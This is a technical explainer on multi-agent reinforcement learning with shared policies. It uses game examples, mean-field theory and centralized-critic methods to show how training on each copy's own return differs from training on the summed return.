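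*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a general test for whether an update is the gradient of some function. The test uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each part of the update changes when each weight changes. If the update is a gradient, the table is symmetric, because the order of the two derivatives does not matter. In rock-paper-scissors, more paper weakens the push toward rock by exactly as much as more rock strengthens the push toward paper. The table is therefore antisymmetric, and the update is not the gradient of any function.

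Every Jacobian is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and most games have both. Games with only the symmetric part are potential games, where simultaneous gradient steps optimize a single function. Letcher and colleagues call games with only the antisymmetric part Hamiltonian games. In these, small steps conserve a quantity, much as a frictionless physical system conserves energy. In their smallest example, one player chooses x to minimize xy, the other chooses y to minimize −xy, and the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium at zero.

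Opposed interests alone don't cause a cycle. In the previous section's zero-sum game of picking 0 or 1, own-return training goes straight to 1. That game has a best action, so T can be the probability of choosing it.

Real training takes steps of finite size, and each step follows a straight line off the circle, so the policy ends up slightly farther from the even mix. In the example above, this distance grows by a factor of √(1 + 3η²) per step, or about 1.5 percent when η is 0.1. Bouteiller and colleagues saw the same slow outward spiral in self-play with a softmax policy.

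The reward curve stays flat while the behavior keeps changing, because a policy's expected return against itself is always zero in a symmetric zero-sum game such as this one. Letcher and colleagues list the lack of a way to measure progress among the basic problems of gradient methods in games.

#### The link to evolutionary biology

Biologists have studied similar motion with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of a population grows when it earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare it with the policy gradient for a softmax policy:

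```
replicator:       rate for a = π(a) [ A(a) ]
policy gradient:  rate for a = π(a) [ π(a)A(a) − Σ_b π(b)²A(b) ]
```

Here A(a) is action a's advantage against the current policy. Because of the extra factor of π(a), an action whose probability has fallen close to zero regains probability slowly, even after it has become the best choice.

The replicator equation and the policy gradient both cycle in rock-paper-scissors, but their average policies over time behave differently. The replicator equation's average converges to the equilibrium in zero-sum games where the equilibrium uses every action. Hennes and colleagues found that the policy gradient's average did not converge to the equilibrium in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. The average did converge for the regret policy gradient, in the version tested in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*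 (2018). Averaging past policies therefore works for some update rules, but not reliably for plain policy gradients.

Other remedies change the update. Letcher and colleagues add a correction computed from the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, and prove that training then reaches stable resting points if it starts close enough to them and takes small steps. Bouteiller and colleagues tested an update that anticipates the other player's next learning step. It spiraled inward to the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, but in Hawk-Dove it settled on playing hawk 70 percent of the time, which is not an equilibrium and gives both copies a lower return than the mixed equilibrium.

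*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that no learning rule reaches an equilibrium in every game and from every starting point if each learner ignores the others' payoffs. The result concerns separate learners, so it leaves open whether some rule that ignores the others' payoffs would always reach an equilibrium when the learners are copies that start out identical. Own-return training does not always do so, and rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample.

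### When all copies have the same payoff

None of this trouble arises if every outcome gives all the copies the same reward. The copies then share one return J, and the own-return update sums the effects of each copy's change on J, which gives the full gradient of J. Own-return training is therefore ordinary gradient ascent on J, and the summed-return update is the same gradient multiplied by the number of copies.

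*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about where this ascent ends. If no small change that all the copies make together raises the common payoff, then no copy can raise it alone, even by a large change in its strategy.

To see why, suppose one copy could gain by switching to some action, and let every copy shift a tiny probability ε toward that action. The chance that exactly one copy switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gains from single switches outweigh any losses from multiple switches, so the common change raises the payoff. This contradicts the premise that no small common change can raise it.

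Emmons and colleagues illustrate both the result and its limits with two self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both serve the same one. If the taxis go to work with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

```
U(p, q) = 1 + p + q − 2pq
```

Without an indicator, p = q, and the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5. If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other can't change the expected payoff, so the policy is an equilibrium. But if one taxi moves to 0.6 and the other to 0.4, the payoff rises to 1.52, and they can continue in those directions until they earn 2. The coin toss therefore maximizes the payoff when p = q, but is a saddle point when p and q can vary separately. Fine-tuning only one taxi's copy of the network wouldn't raise the payoff, but changing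 both copies in different ways could. An agent indicator lets the taxis behave differently while still sharing one network.

Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally best shared policy is stable under small joint deviations of this kind if and only if it is deterministic. To measure how often the best shared policy is unstable, they generated 100 games with random common payoffs for every combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, and searched for the best policy with 20 runs of two algorithms. The best policy they found was unstable in 36 to 60 percent of the games, depending on the number of players and actions. In games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same action, it was always stable.

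These theorems concern probabilities that a learner can adjust freely, one action at a time. A neural network may get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though a better policy exists nearby, and then the guarantee does not apply. Emmons and colleagues also note that their proof does not directly extend to policies that draw continuous actions from a normal distribution, because such a policy cannot move a little probability onto one action alone.

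### One network in two seats with different interests

The taxis share a goal, so a missing indicator lowers the team's earnings without favoring either taxi. The effect is different when the agents' interests conflict. *Multi agent policy optimization in competitive settings*, a question on the RLlib library's user forum, describes such a case. Agents A and B share parameters, and each can cooperate or compete. Acting alone, A earns 35 and B earns 55. If they cooperate, each earns 50. The poster expected B never to cooperate, since it would lose 5, but worried that the library might maximize the total, which is 100 with cooperation and 90 without.

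Suppose cooperation takes place only if both agents choose it, which they do with probabilities a and b. A's expected return is 35 + 15ab and B's is 55 − 5ab. If the network receives an indicator and can set a and b separately, own-return training pushes a up at the rate 15b and b down at the rate 5a. B learns to refuse, as the poster expected. Without an indicator or any other input that distinguishes the seats, a and b are one number, c, and the two pushes act on it together:

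| | Seats distinguishable | Seats indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| Own-return | a: +15b, b: −5a; B refuses | c: 15c − 5c = +10c; both cooperate |
| Summed-return | a: +10b, b: +10a; both cooperate | c: +20c; both cooperate |

Own-return training can therefore produce the cooperation the poster worried about, even though the program never adds one agent's reward to the other's. The shared weights in effect sum the two rewards, because the network cannot accept in one seat and refuse in the other. Full cooperation is a shared equilibrium because an agent in a randomly chosen seat gains 5 from it on average (half of A's 15 minus half of B's 5). B would still earn 5 more by refusing. When the network can tell the seats apart and adjust its behavior in each one freely, no shared equilibrium leaves B such a gain, because a deviation could change B's behavior alone.

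The program never gives B a weight on A's return, though someone who saw only the trained policy might conclude that B had learned to value it. An agent in B's seat with its own network would cooperate only if it put an effective weight w above 1/3 on A's return, making −5 + 15w positive. B's cooperation also depends on the mix of training data. If less than a quarter of the batch came from seat A, B's losses would outweigh A's gains and the shared policy would refuse in both seats.

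Own-return training can differ from summed-return training even without the indicator. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with no indicator learn to defect, because averaging over seats combines only each seat's effect on its own return.

An indicator may also take time to work, because the seats still share most of their weights. Suppose the network computes each seat's tendency to cooperate as one shared number plus one number for that seat, and a softmax turns the sum into a probability. If all the numbers start at zero, own-return training initially raises B's cooperation too, from 50 to about 52 percent, because A's gain raises the shared number faster than B's loss lowers B's total. As A approaches full cooperation, its effect on the shared number fades, and B's cooperation then falls toward zero. If training stopped early, B would still cooperate against its own interest, even with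 the indicator.

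## Does the difference shrink when there are very many copies?

The difference between own-return and summed-return training does not necessarily shrink when a shared policy runs thousands of copies. A single copy then has almost no effect on any other, so each cross effect that the own-return estimator leaves out is close to zero. But the estimator leaves out thousands of these effects for every copy, and their sum may not vanish. In the game below, the sum grows with the number of copies.

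### A public-goods game with n copies

Each of n copies puts a contribution c, between 0 and 1, into a common pot. The pot triples in value and the copies split it equally, so copy i's return is

```
R_i = 3 × (average contribution) − c_i
```

If one copy alone contributes one more unit, it gets back 3/n, so its own reward changes by 3/n − 1. Each of the other copies also receives 3/n. If all n copies contribute one more unit, each gets back 3, so each copy's reward rises by 2, whatever the value of n.

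| Copies | Own effect | Effect of one other copy | Effect of all the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +2 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | +2 |
| 100 | −0.97 | 0.03 | 2.97 | +2 |

With two copies, contributing raises a copy's own return, and both estimators train the policy to contribute everything. With three, contributing has no effect on a copy's own return. With four or more, own-return training pushes contributions down to 0, where each copy's return is 0, while summed-return training pushes them up to 1, where each copy's return is 2. An update that gave the other copies' returns an effective weight w would raise contributions if w exceeded (n − 3)/(3(n − 1)). That threshold is 0.11 for four copies and approaches 1/3 as n grows.

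Suppose 100 copies contribute everything and one of them stops. It gains 0.97, and the other 99 lose 0.03 each, or 2.97 in total.

As in the experiments of Freed and colleagues, the summed-return estimate is much noisier than the own-return estimate. If each of 100 copies contributes everything or nothing with equal probability, and the average return of 1 is subtracted as a baseline, the own-return estimate from one episode, expressed per copy, averages −0.97 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The summed-return estimate averages +2 with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Although the own-return estimate is less noisy, following it leads every copy to earn nothing.

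### Two limits for an infinite population

Mathematicians often study large populations by letting the number of agents go to infinity. They replace the individual agents with a distribution μ, the share of the population in each state, and study one representative agent that faces this distribution. The non-cooperative version is called a mean-field game, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In the cooperative version, mean-field control, one planner picks a policy for everybody, and the solution is the social optimum, the policy with the best average result for the population.

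Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, define both in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Let J(α, μ) be the expected discounted cost of an agent that follows policy α while the population has distribution μ:

```
J(α, μ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t f(x_t, α(x_t), μ) ]
```

Here x_t is the agent's state at step t and f is the cost of one step. The distribution μ can also affect how the agent's state changes. Write μ(α) for the distribution the population settles into when everyone follows α. The two problems are then:

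| | Mean-field game | Mean-field control |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | α̂ minimizes J(α, μ̂) over α | α* minimizes J(α, μ(α)) over α |
| Population | μ̂ = μ(α̂) | μ(α), which changes with α |

The game and the control problem have the same cost function, and in both solutions the population matches the policy. They differ in whether the population changes as α varies. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the game, one agent's influence is infinitesimal, so the population stays fixed when that agent tries another policy. In the control problem, everyone adopts the new policy, so the population changes too.

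In the public-goods game, the population affects a player's reward only through its average contribution, m. A player in the mean-field game maximizes 3m − c with m fixed, so it contributes nothing. The planner maximizes 3c − c, so it has everyone contribute everything. The slopes of these objectives in c, −1 and +2, are the limits of the own effect and the total in the table above. The mean-field game is thus the infinite-population counterpart of own-return training, and its solution corresponds to a shared equilibrium.

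The missing +3 is the sum of cross effects that individually vanish. To express the corresponding effect in the general theory, Carmona and colleagues describe each solution with two equations, one for how an agent's state moves and one for how much a small change in that state would affect later costs. For mean-field control, the second equation has an extra term, the change in other agents' costs when this agent's state changes, averaged over the population. This term stays finite because it measures the response to a shift in the whole distribution.

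The planner could always choose the equilibrium policy, so the social optimum never has a higher cost than an equilibrium. The ratio of the two costs is called the "price of anarchy", and it equals 1 in a model of electric-vehicle charging that Carmona and colleagues cite. A large population therefore doesn't guarantee a conflict between the two solutions either.

The infinite limit can be misleading when all copies have the same payoff. Suppose the designer pays every copy the average return, which is twice the average contribution. With n copies, each unit a copy contributes raises its own payoff by 2/n. This effect is small but positive, so own-return training still leads to full contribution. With infinitely many copies, the effect is exactly zero, so no copy has a reason to prefer one contribution to another. Every contribution level, including zero, is then an equilibrium of the mean-field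 game.

### One algorithm with two learning rates

Angiuli and colleagues propose a single algorithm that can approximate either solution. It is a form of Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. The entry estimates the total cost of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards.

The program simulates only one agent. It does not observe a population, so it estimates μ from the states this agent visits, with a separate estimate for each time step of an episode. At the start, every entry in the table is zero and every state has an equal share of the population. Each episode then goes as follows:

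1. The program draws a starting state from its latest estimate of the population at the end of an episode.
2. It moves the population estimate for the current time step toward the state the agent is in, by a fraction ρ_μ of the distance.
3. The agent takes the action with the lowest Q-value or, with a small probability, a random action.
4. The environment returns the cost of that action, given the estimated population, and the agent's next state.
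5. The program moves Q(x, a) by a fraction ρ_Q toward a target, which is that cost plus γ times the lowest Q-value in the next state.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. In symbols, with 1(x) for a distribution that has all its weight on state x, and x′ for the next state, the two updates are

```
μ        ←  μ + ρ_μ [ 1(x) − μ ]
Q(x, a)  ←  Q(x, a) + ρ_Q [ f(x, a, μ) + γ min_b Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a) ]
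```

If ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, the table adapts to a population that barely changes. The agent finds its best reply, and the population slowly drifts toward that reply. The process can end only where the two agree, which is the Nash equilibrium. If ρ_μ is much larger than ρ_Q, the population estimate follows every change in the policy almost at once. Angiuli and colleagues argue that the table's values then reflect the population's response, and that this leads to the social optimum.

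#### A test with a known answer

They tried the algorithm on a problem they could also solve by formula. Agents move along a line, subject to random disturbances, and each pays the following cost per unit of time:

```
½a² + 0.25(x − 1.5m)² + 0.5(x − 0.6)² + 5m²
```

Here a is the agent's velocity, x its position, and m the population's average position. The first term penalizes fast movement. The next two pull the agent toward 1.5 times the average position and toward 0.6. The last term penalizes every agent when the average is far from zero. No single agent can move the average, so in the mean-field game every agent ignores this last penalty.

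According to the formulas, the population's average position is 0.8 in the game and about 0.054 under control. Once the population has settled, each agent's cost per unit of time is 3.26 in the game and 0.16 under control. These figures exclude the cost of random scatter, which is the same in both.

Both runs lasted 80,000 episodes. The population's learning rate in episode k was 1/(1 + k) raised to a power, and the table's rate fell similarly with the number of visits to each entry. With powers of 0.85 for the population and 0.55 for the table, the population estimate changed more slowly than the table, and the algorithm approximated the solution of the game. With powers of 0.15 and 0.65, the population estimate changed faster than the table, and the algorithm approximated the solution of the control problem. By the last episode, a new observation moved the population estimate about 0.007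 percent of the way toward that observation in the first run and 18 percent in the second.

The second result was less steady, with an error in the average position that kept oscillating. Angiuli and colleagues averaged over the last 10,000 episodes to reduce the noise. They note that a power of 0.15 breaks the usual condition for convergence, which requires the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum.

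#### Why speed alone is not enough

The ratio of the rates cannot be the whole explanation. Training can settle only where the average changes in μ and Q are both zero, and changing the rates does not move those points because each rate only multiplies the change. If the program evaluates every action against the same population estimate, those points are the Nash equilibria at any ratio.

In the public-goods game, when the average contribution is m, contributing everything earns 3m − 1 and contributing nothing earns 3m. Contributing nothing therefore looks better by 1, however quickly m follows the policy. The ranking reverses if each action has its own estimate of what m would be if everyone took that action. Contributing everything then earns 3 − 1 = 2, and contributing nothing earns 0.

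*Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023) corrects the method for mean-field control by requiring the program to update a separate population distribution for every pair of state and action. The 2021 derivation already evaluates each action against the population that would result if everyone took it in that state, but the program printed in the same paper has no such separate estimates. That program may have succeeded in the test partly because of its high learning rate. When each new state receives 18 percent of the weight, the estimated population partly moves with the agent, which supplies some of the missing connection between the agent's actions and the population.

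When a shared policy is trained on each copy's own return, contributions in the public-goods game still fall to zero, even though every copy changes as soon as the weights do. The outcome depends on whether the update credits an action with the change in the population's behavior, not on how fast the population responds.

Later work has strengthened the theory behind the algorithm. The 2021 argument assumes that both updates have stable resting points. The 2023 paper gives precise conditions for convergence when the agent no longer always picks the best action but gives other actions some probability too, using a smoothed choice rule. An, Lu and Wu (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, analyze fixed learning rates. They construct a single function of the population estimate and the Q-values that tracks progress toward a solution, and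 use it to analyze the whole range of rates.

The original algorithm lets an agent's cost depend on other agents' states but not on their actions, so it does not directly cover a public-goods game. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2021), extends the algorithm to costs that depend on other agents' actions and to tasks of fixed length. One example is a crowd of traders all selling off their holdings.

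### How large a population has to be

Real programs run a finite number of copies, so it matters how well the limits describe them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reviews the standard guarantee for mean-field games, which assumes that small changes in the population cause only proportionately small changes in rewards and in how states evolve. Under this assumption, if n agents all use the equilibrium policy of the infinite game, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, and ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The value of 1/√n is 0.316 for 10 agents, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000, and ε is that value multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem.

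Most multi-agent benchmarks have between 2 and 25 agents, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that the guarantee is uninformative at that size because the gain it permits is about as large as the payoffs. It becomes informative for traffic systems or electricity markets with a thousand participants or more. The guarantee is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error in a particular game can be much smaller. In the public-goods game, the infinite-population equilibrium is to contribute nothing. With two copies, one could gain 0.5 by contributing instead, but with three or more, no copy can gain by switching.

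The guarantee limits only what one agent can gain by changing alone. In the public-goods game, the whole group could still gain 2 per copy by changing together, however many copies there are.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates this second gap with a traffic example. The first road always has a cost of 1 per driver, while the second has a cost equal to the share of drivers who use it. In an infinite population, everyone takes the second road, at a cost of 1 each. A planner would send half the drivers down each road, for an average cost of 0.75. Garrido-Merchán says that the gap exists at every population size. This is true of the equilibrium where everyone takes the second road, provided there are at least two drivers. But with two or three drivers, another equilibrium has the same average cost as the planner's solution. In it, one driver stays on the first road, because switching would put everyone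 on the second road and raise its cost to 1. With four or more drivers, even the best equilibrium has a higher average cost than the planner's solution. The average cost of that equilibrium is 0.81 with four drivers and approaches 1 as the population grows.

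## Does a critic that sees the other agents make the policy care about them?

Many training programs give the learner the other agents' observations and actions through a critic, a second network that predicts future return. The critic's predictions replace or correct the sampled returns in the policy's update. Researchers call this arrangement actor-critic learning, and they call the policy the actor.

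A centralized critic takes input that no single agent has when it acts, such as all the agents' observations and actions. A decentralized critic takes only one agent's observations and actions. Either kind can predict one agent's return or a team's. If a centralized critic predicts only agent i's return, and the program uses that prediction only to evaluate agent i's actions, then the other agents' rewards get no weight in the update. A programmer can break either condition by accident.

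### Two methods with centralized critics

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent i has its own actor and its own critic, Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_n), where x stands for the observations of all n agents and a_1 to a_n are their actions. The critic learns to match the target

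```
y_i = r_i + γ Q_i′(x′, a_1′, …, a_n′)
```

Here r_i is agent i's reward and x′ is what the agents observe next. Q_i′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and slowly updated copies of the actors supply the next actions. The formula uses every agent's action but only agent i's reward. Lowe and colleagues point out that the agents can therefore have any rewards, including conflicting ones.

If the actor samples its actions, its update is the score-function estimator with Q_i in place of the return:

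```
E[ ∇log π_i(a_i | o_i) · Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_n) ]
```

The version that gave MADDPG its name uses a deterministic actor μ_i, which outputs one continuous action, such as a force, instead of probabilities. The program works out how the critic's prediction would change if agent i's action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor accordingly:

```
E[ ∇μ_i(o_i) · ∂Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_n)/∂a_i ]     at a_i = μ_i(o_i)
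```

The training data come from a replay buffer, which stores past experience. The program recomputes agent i's action with the current actor and takes the other agents' actions from the buffer.

The critic takes everyone's actions as input because the other agents keep learning. As they change, the same action by agent i can have different results, so old experience misleads a critic that sees only agent i. When the critic sees all the actions, it doesn't matter which policies chose them. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, but that many later methods adopted its centralized critic.

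MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), the method tested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, has a critic V(s) that sees the global state s but not the actions. The actor maximizes the clipped PPO objective with a separate ratio for each agent, and the critic minimizes a clipped version of the squared error between V(s) and the observed return. The critic affects the actor through the advantage, which the program computes by generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

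```
δ_i,t = r_i,t + γ V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)
A_i,t = δ_i,t + (γλ) δ_i,t+1 + (γλ)² δ_i,t+2 + …
```

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. With λ = 0, the estimate includes only one observed reward and replaces all later ones with the critic's prediction, which is called bootstrapping. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the full observed return minus V(s_t).

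The MAPPO experiments cover only tasks in which all agents receive the same reward, so the critic predicts a single return. The subscript on r_i matters when agents have separate rewards.

### Why the extra input leaves the objective alone

Q_i is agent i's expected return given the observations and actions. Including the other agents' actions only makes this prediction more specific. Multiplying agent i's score by Q_i instead of the sampled return leaves the expected product unchanged, so the update still estimates agent i's effect on its own return, a diagonal cell of the table of terms.

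In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.5, a centralized critic for copy 1 predicts the exact payoff of each pair of actions. A decentralized critic sees only copy 1's action, so it predicts 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

| Actions | Copy 1's score | Score × centralized prediction | Score × decentralized prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| C, D | 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
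| D, C | −2 | −2 × 5 = −10 | −2 × 3 = −6 |
| D, D | −2 | −2 × 1 = −2 | −2 × 3 = −6 |
| Average | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Variance | | 32.75 | 20.25 |

Both critics push copy 1 toward defection at the same average rate, but the centralized one gives a noisier update.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves both facts in general. Once the critics have converged, the expected policy gradients are equal, and the centralized critic's gradient has at least as much variance. Any extra variance comes from what the other agents might see and do, which a decentralized critic has already averaged over. The theorems assume a common reward, but the equality requires only that a decentralized prediction be the average of the centralized ones. This also holds when agents have different rewards and each critic predicts the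 return of one agent.

Their result is more surprising because the agents share one reward, and researchers often expected centralized critics to help such agents cooperate. Lyu and colleagues use the Climb Game, in which two agents earn 11 if both choose the first of three actions but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Against a partner that acts at random, the first action earns about −6.3 on average. A centralized critic quickly learns that the pair could earn 11, but the policy's update still averages over what the partner does. With both kinds of critic, the agents settled on the third action and earned 5. A single controller that chose both agents' actions learned to earn 11.

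In Lyu and colleagues' larger experiments, including StarCraft battles and predator-prey tasks, the two kinds of critic mostly led to similar performance. Where results differed, training with the centralized critic was often less stable. In Dec-Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and two agents earn the most by listening to locate it and then opening the other door together. Agents trained with a centralized critic learned to open a door chosen in advance, without listening. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy policy updates, which make precise coordination harder to learn.

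Critics must also learn while the policies change, and extra information can make that easier. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards, but MAPPO's critic can. Giving the critic this information raised the average score from 20.75 to 23.04 with five players, but not with two, where the score was 23.89 with it and 24.00 without it. The five-player gain comes from better predictions of a return that all players share, so it isn't evidence that the policy learns to pursue other agents' rewards.

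A follow-up, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024), shows that a critic can bias the update if its input leaves something out. Many centralized critics see the state of the environment but not what the agents have observed so far. In a task like Dec-Tiger, listening does not move the tiger, so a critic that sees only the tiger's position cannot assign a higher value after listening than before. The paper recommends giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories. It reports no significant performance gaps on most of the benchmarks it tested, many of which hide little from the agents.

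Whose reward the policy learns to pursue also depends on how the update uses the critic's prediction. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) defines a separate centralized value function V^i(s) for each agent's own reward. These value functions predict the same thing in both of the paper's updates, but the update for self-interested agents uses each agent's own return, while the update for a cooperative team uses the summed return.

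### Bootstrapping from an average of everyone's return

Suppose two copies have different rewards but share one critic V(s), and s contains no agent indicator. The critic receives the same input for both copies, so it has to give both the same prediction. Training compares that prediction with copy 1's return and with copy 2's, and the single number with the smallest squared error is their average:

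```
V(s) = ½ [ V_1(s) + V_2(s) ]
```

where V_1 and V_2 are the copies' true expected returns. With λ = 0, copy i's advantage becomes

```
A_i = r_i + ½ γ [ V_1(s′) + V_2(s′) ] − V(s)
```

The last term is a valid baseline, even though it includes the other copy's return, because the critic makes that prediction before the copy acts. A baseline computed from the other copy's observed return in the same episode would not be valid, because the action may already have affected it. The middle term depends on the next state s′, which the copy's action helps determine. The update therefore credits the action with its effect on both copies' future returns, weighted equally, but it includes only the copy's own immediate reward.

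This result follows from the formulas, and a small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how much it can matter. Suppose the players choose at one step and receive their payoffs at the next, and the state in between records both choices. The shared critic then assigns 3 to mutual cooperation, 1 to mutual defection and 2.5, the average of 0 and 5, to either mixed outcome. At p = 0.5, its average prediction is 2.75 after cooperating and 1.75 after defecting. A critic trained for copy 1 alone would average 1.5 after cooperating and 3 after defecting. With the shared critic, delaying the payoff by one step therefore reverses the direction of the update, even though the program never adds the two rewards. The shared critic predicts a higher value for cooperating at every value of p, so training leads to full cooperation.

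If the program instead uses the full observed return, copy i's advantage at the first step is R_i − V(s). The critic's average is then only a baseline, so the leak disappears and training leads to defection again.

#### How the leak depends on λ

GAE lies between these cases. A reward that arrives k steps after an action enters the advantage partly as an observed reward, with a share of λ^k, and partly through the critic, with the remaining share of 1 − λ^k. The critic splits its share equally between the two copies. Relative to a copy's own reward at the same delay, the other copy's reward therefore has the effective weight

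```
w_k = (1 − λ^k) / (1 + λ^k)
```

This assumes that the critic has converged and that the state contains everything needed to predict future rewards. The discount γ cancels because it affects both copies equally. For λ = 0.9, the weights are:

| Steps until the reward | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weight w | 0 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The same policy can therefore give the other copy's reward almost no weight when it comes soon and nearly as much weight as its own when it comes late. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the thresholds for w are 1/4 and 2/3, training with λ = 0.9 leads to full defection if the payoffs arrive within four steps, full cooperation if they take 16 steps or more, and a mixture in between.

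#### Where the leak can occur

The conditions for this leak exist in published code. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PPO) with TorchRL Tutorial*, Bettini trains three simulated robots to reach separate goals. Each robot has its own reward for approaching its goal and avoiding collisions, plus a shared bonus when all have arrived. The robots share one critic, which takes their joined observations as input and so, as Bettini notes, gives every robot the same value. The program computes GAE with λ = 0.9 from these values and each robot's own rewards.

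With n agents, the formula becomes w_k = (1 − λ^k) / (1 + (n − 1)λ^k), so another robot's reward ten steps later would have a weight of about 0.38. This probably has a modest effect on behavior in this task because the robots influence one another mainly by colliding, but the tutorial tracks only average reward, so the effect can't be isolated from its results.

Bettini advises against sharing a critic when agents have different reward functions, and permits it here because the robots have the same one. Having the same reward function is not enough for a centralized critic, because two robots still earn different rewards if one is near its goal and the other is far away. To predict a particular agent's return, the critic needs an agent indicator, a separate output for each agent, or input arranged from that agent's point of view.

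Some of the inputs tested with MAPPO would meet this requirement:

| Critic input | What it contains | Can the critic tell whose return to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated observations | Every agent's observation, joined together | No |
| Environment-provided state | General information, without the agent's identity | No |
| Agent-specific state | The environment-provided state plus one agent's observation | Yes, if that observation identifies the agent |
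| Pruned agent-specific state | The same, without repeated features | Yes, on the same condition |

The two agent-specific inputs were meant to improve the critic's predictions. Both performed strongly in StarCraft, while the environment-provided state did worse on harder maps and the concatenated observations did poorly, especially with many agents. Because every agent had the same reward, the critic could not mix up different agents' returns with any of the four inputs. With individual rewards, the choice of input would also determine whether the policy gives weight to the other agents' rewards.

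### When the gradient passes through another agent's action

Another leak can arise in deterministic methods such as MADDPG even if every agent has its own critic. It depends on how the program fills in the actions when it updates a shared actor μ with weights θ. There are two natural ways to write the quantity that the actor should increase for agent i:

```
only agent i's action recomputed:
    Q_i(x, a_1, …, μ(o_i; θ), …, a_n)

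every action recomputed:
    Q_i(x, μ(o_1; θ), …, μ(o_n; θ))
```

In the upper expression, the other actions are fixed numbers from the replay buffer, so θ affects Q_i only through agent i's action. In the lower one, θ affects Q_i through every action, and automatic differentiation follows all of these paths:

```
∇Q_i = Σ_j ∇μ(o_j; θ) · ∂Q_i/∂a_j
```

The terms with j different from i are cross effects, which train the shared actor to choose agent j's action to benefit agent i. Summing the expression over all agents gives every cell of the table of terms, so the program trains the actor on the summed return.

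The public-goods game can show the difference because its actions are continuous. With four copies, if the program recomputes only copy i's contribution, the slope equals the own effect, −0.25, and the policy learns to contribute nothing. If it recomputes all four contributions, the slope equals the total effect, +2, and the policy learns to contribute everything.

The remedy is to stop the gradient at the other agents' actions. The program can still recompute those actions with the current policy, but it must treat them as constants. This matters less when each agent has a separate actor, because the gradient through agent j's action then reaches only agent j's weights, which agent i's update doesn't change. Replacing separate actors with one shared network can therefore change the objective even if the loss code stays the same.

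Lowe and colleagues avoid the leak by replacing only agent i's action in their formula. *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, part of the documentation for CleanMARL, a set of multi-agent algorithms, describes the case where the leak can occur, in which all agents share a single actor. It says that agents with individual rewards can have separate centralized critics. Those critics keep the predictions separate, but the program still has to block the gradient through the other agents' actions.

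Separate predictions matter even more here than in MAPPO, because a deterministic actor learns only from the critic's slope, not directly from observed rewards. If all agents share a centralized critic without an agent indicator, it predicts their average return, including the immediate reward. In the public-goods game with four copies, that average rises by 0.5 for each unit a copy contributes. The policy would therefore learn to contribute everything, even if the program stopped the gradient at the other copies' actions. When agents share parameters, the XuanCe library adds agent identities to the input of its Q-networks so that one network can learn a different value for each agent.

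Neither leak changes the objective when the agents' rewards are identical. Bettini's *Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (DDPG) with TorchRL Tutorial* trains two chasers with a shared actor and a shared critic that sees both chasers' actions. Both chasers receive the same reward whenever either one touches the evader, so a gradient through the partner's action still points toward a higher return for both. If each chaser were rewarded only for its own catches, the same shared critic would train them to maximize the team's total.

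## What changes when gradients pass through messages between agents?

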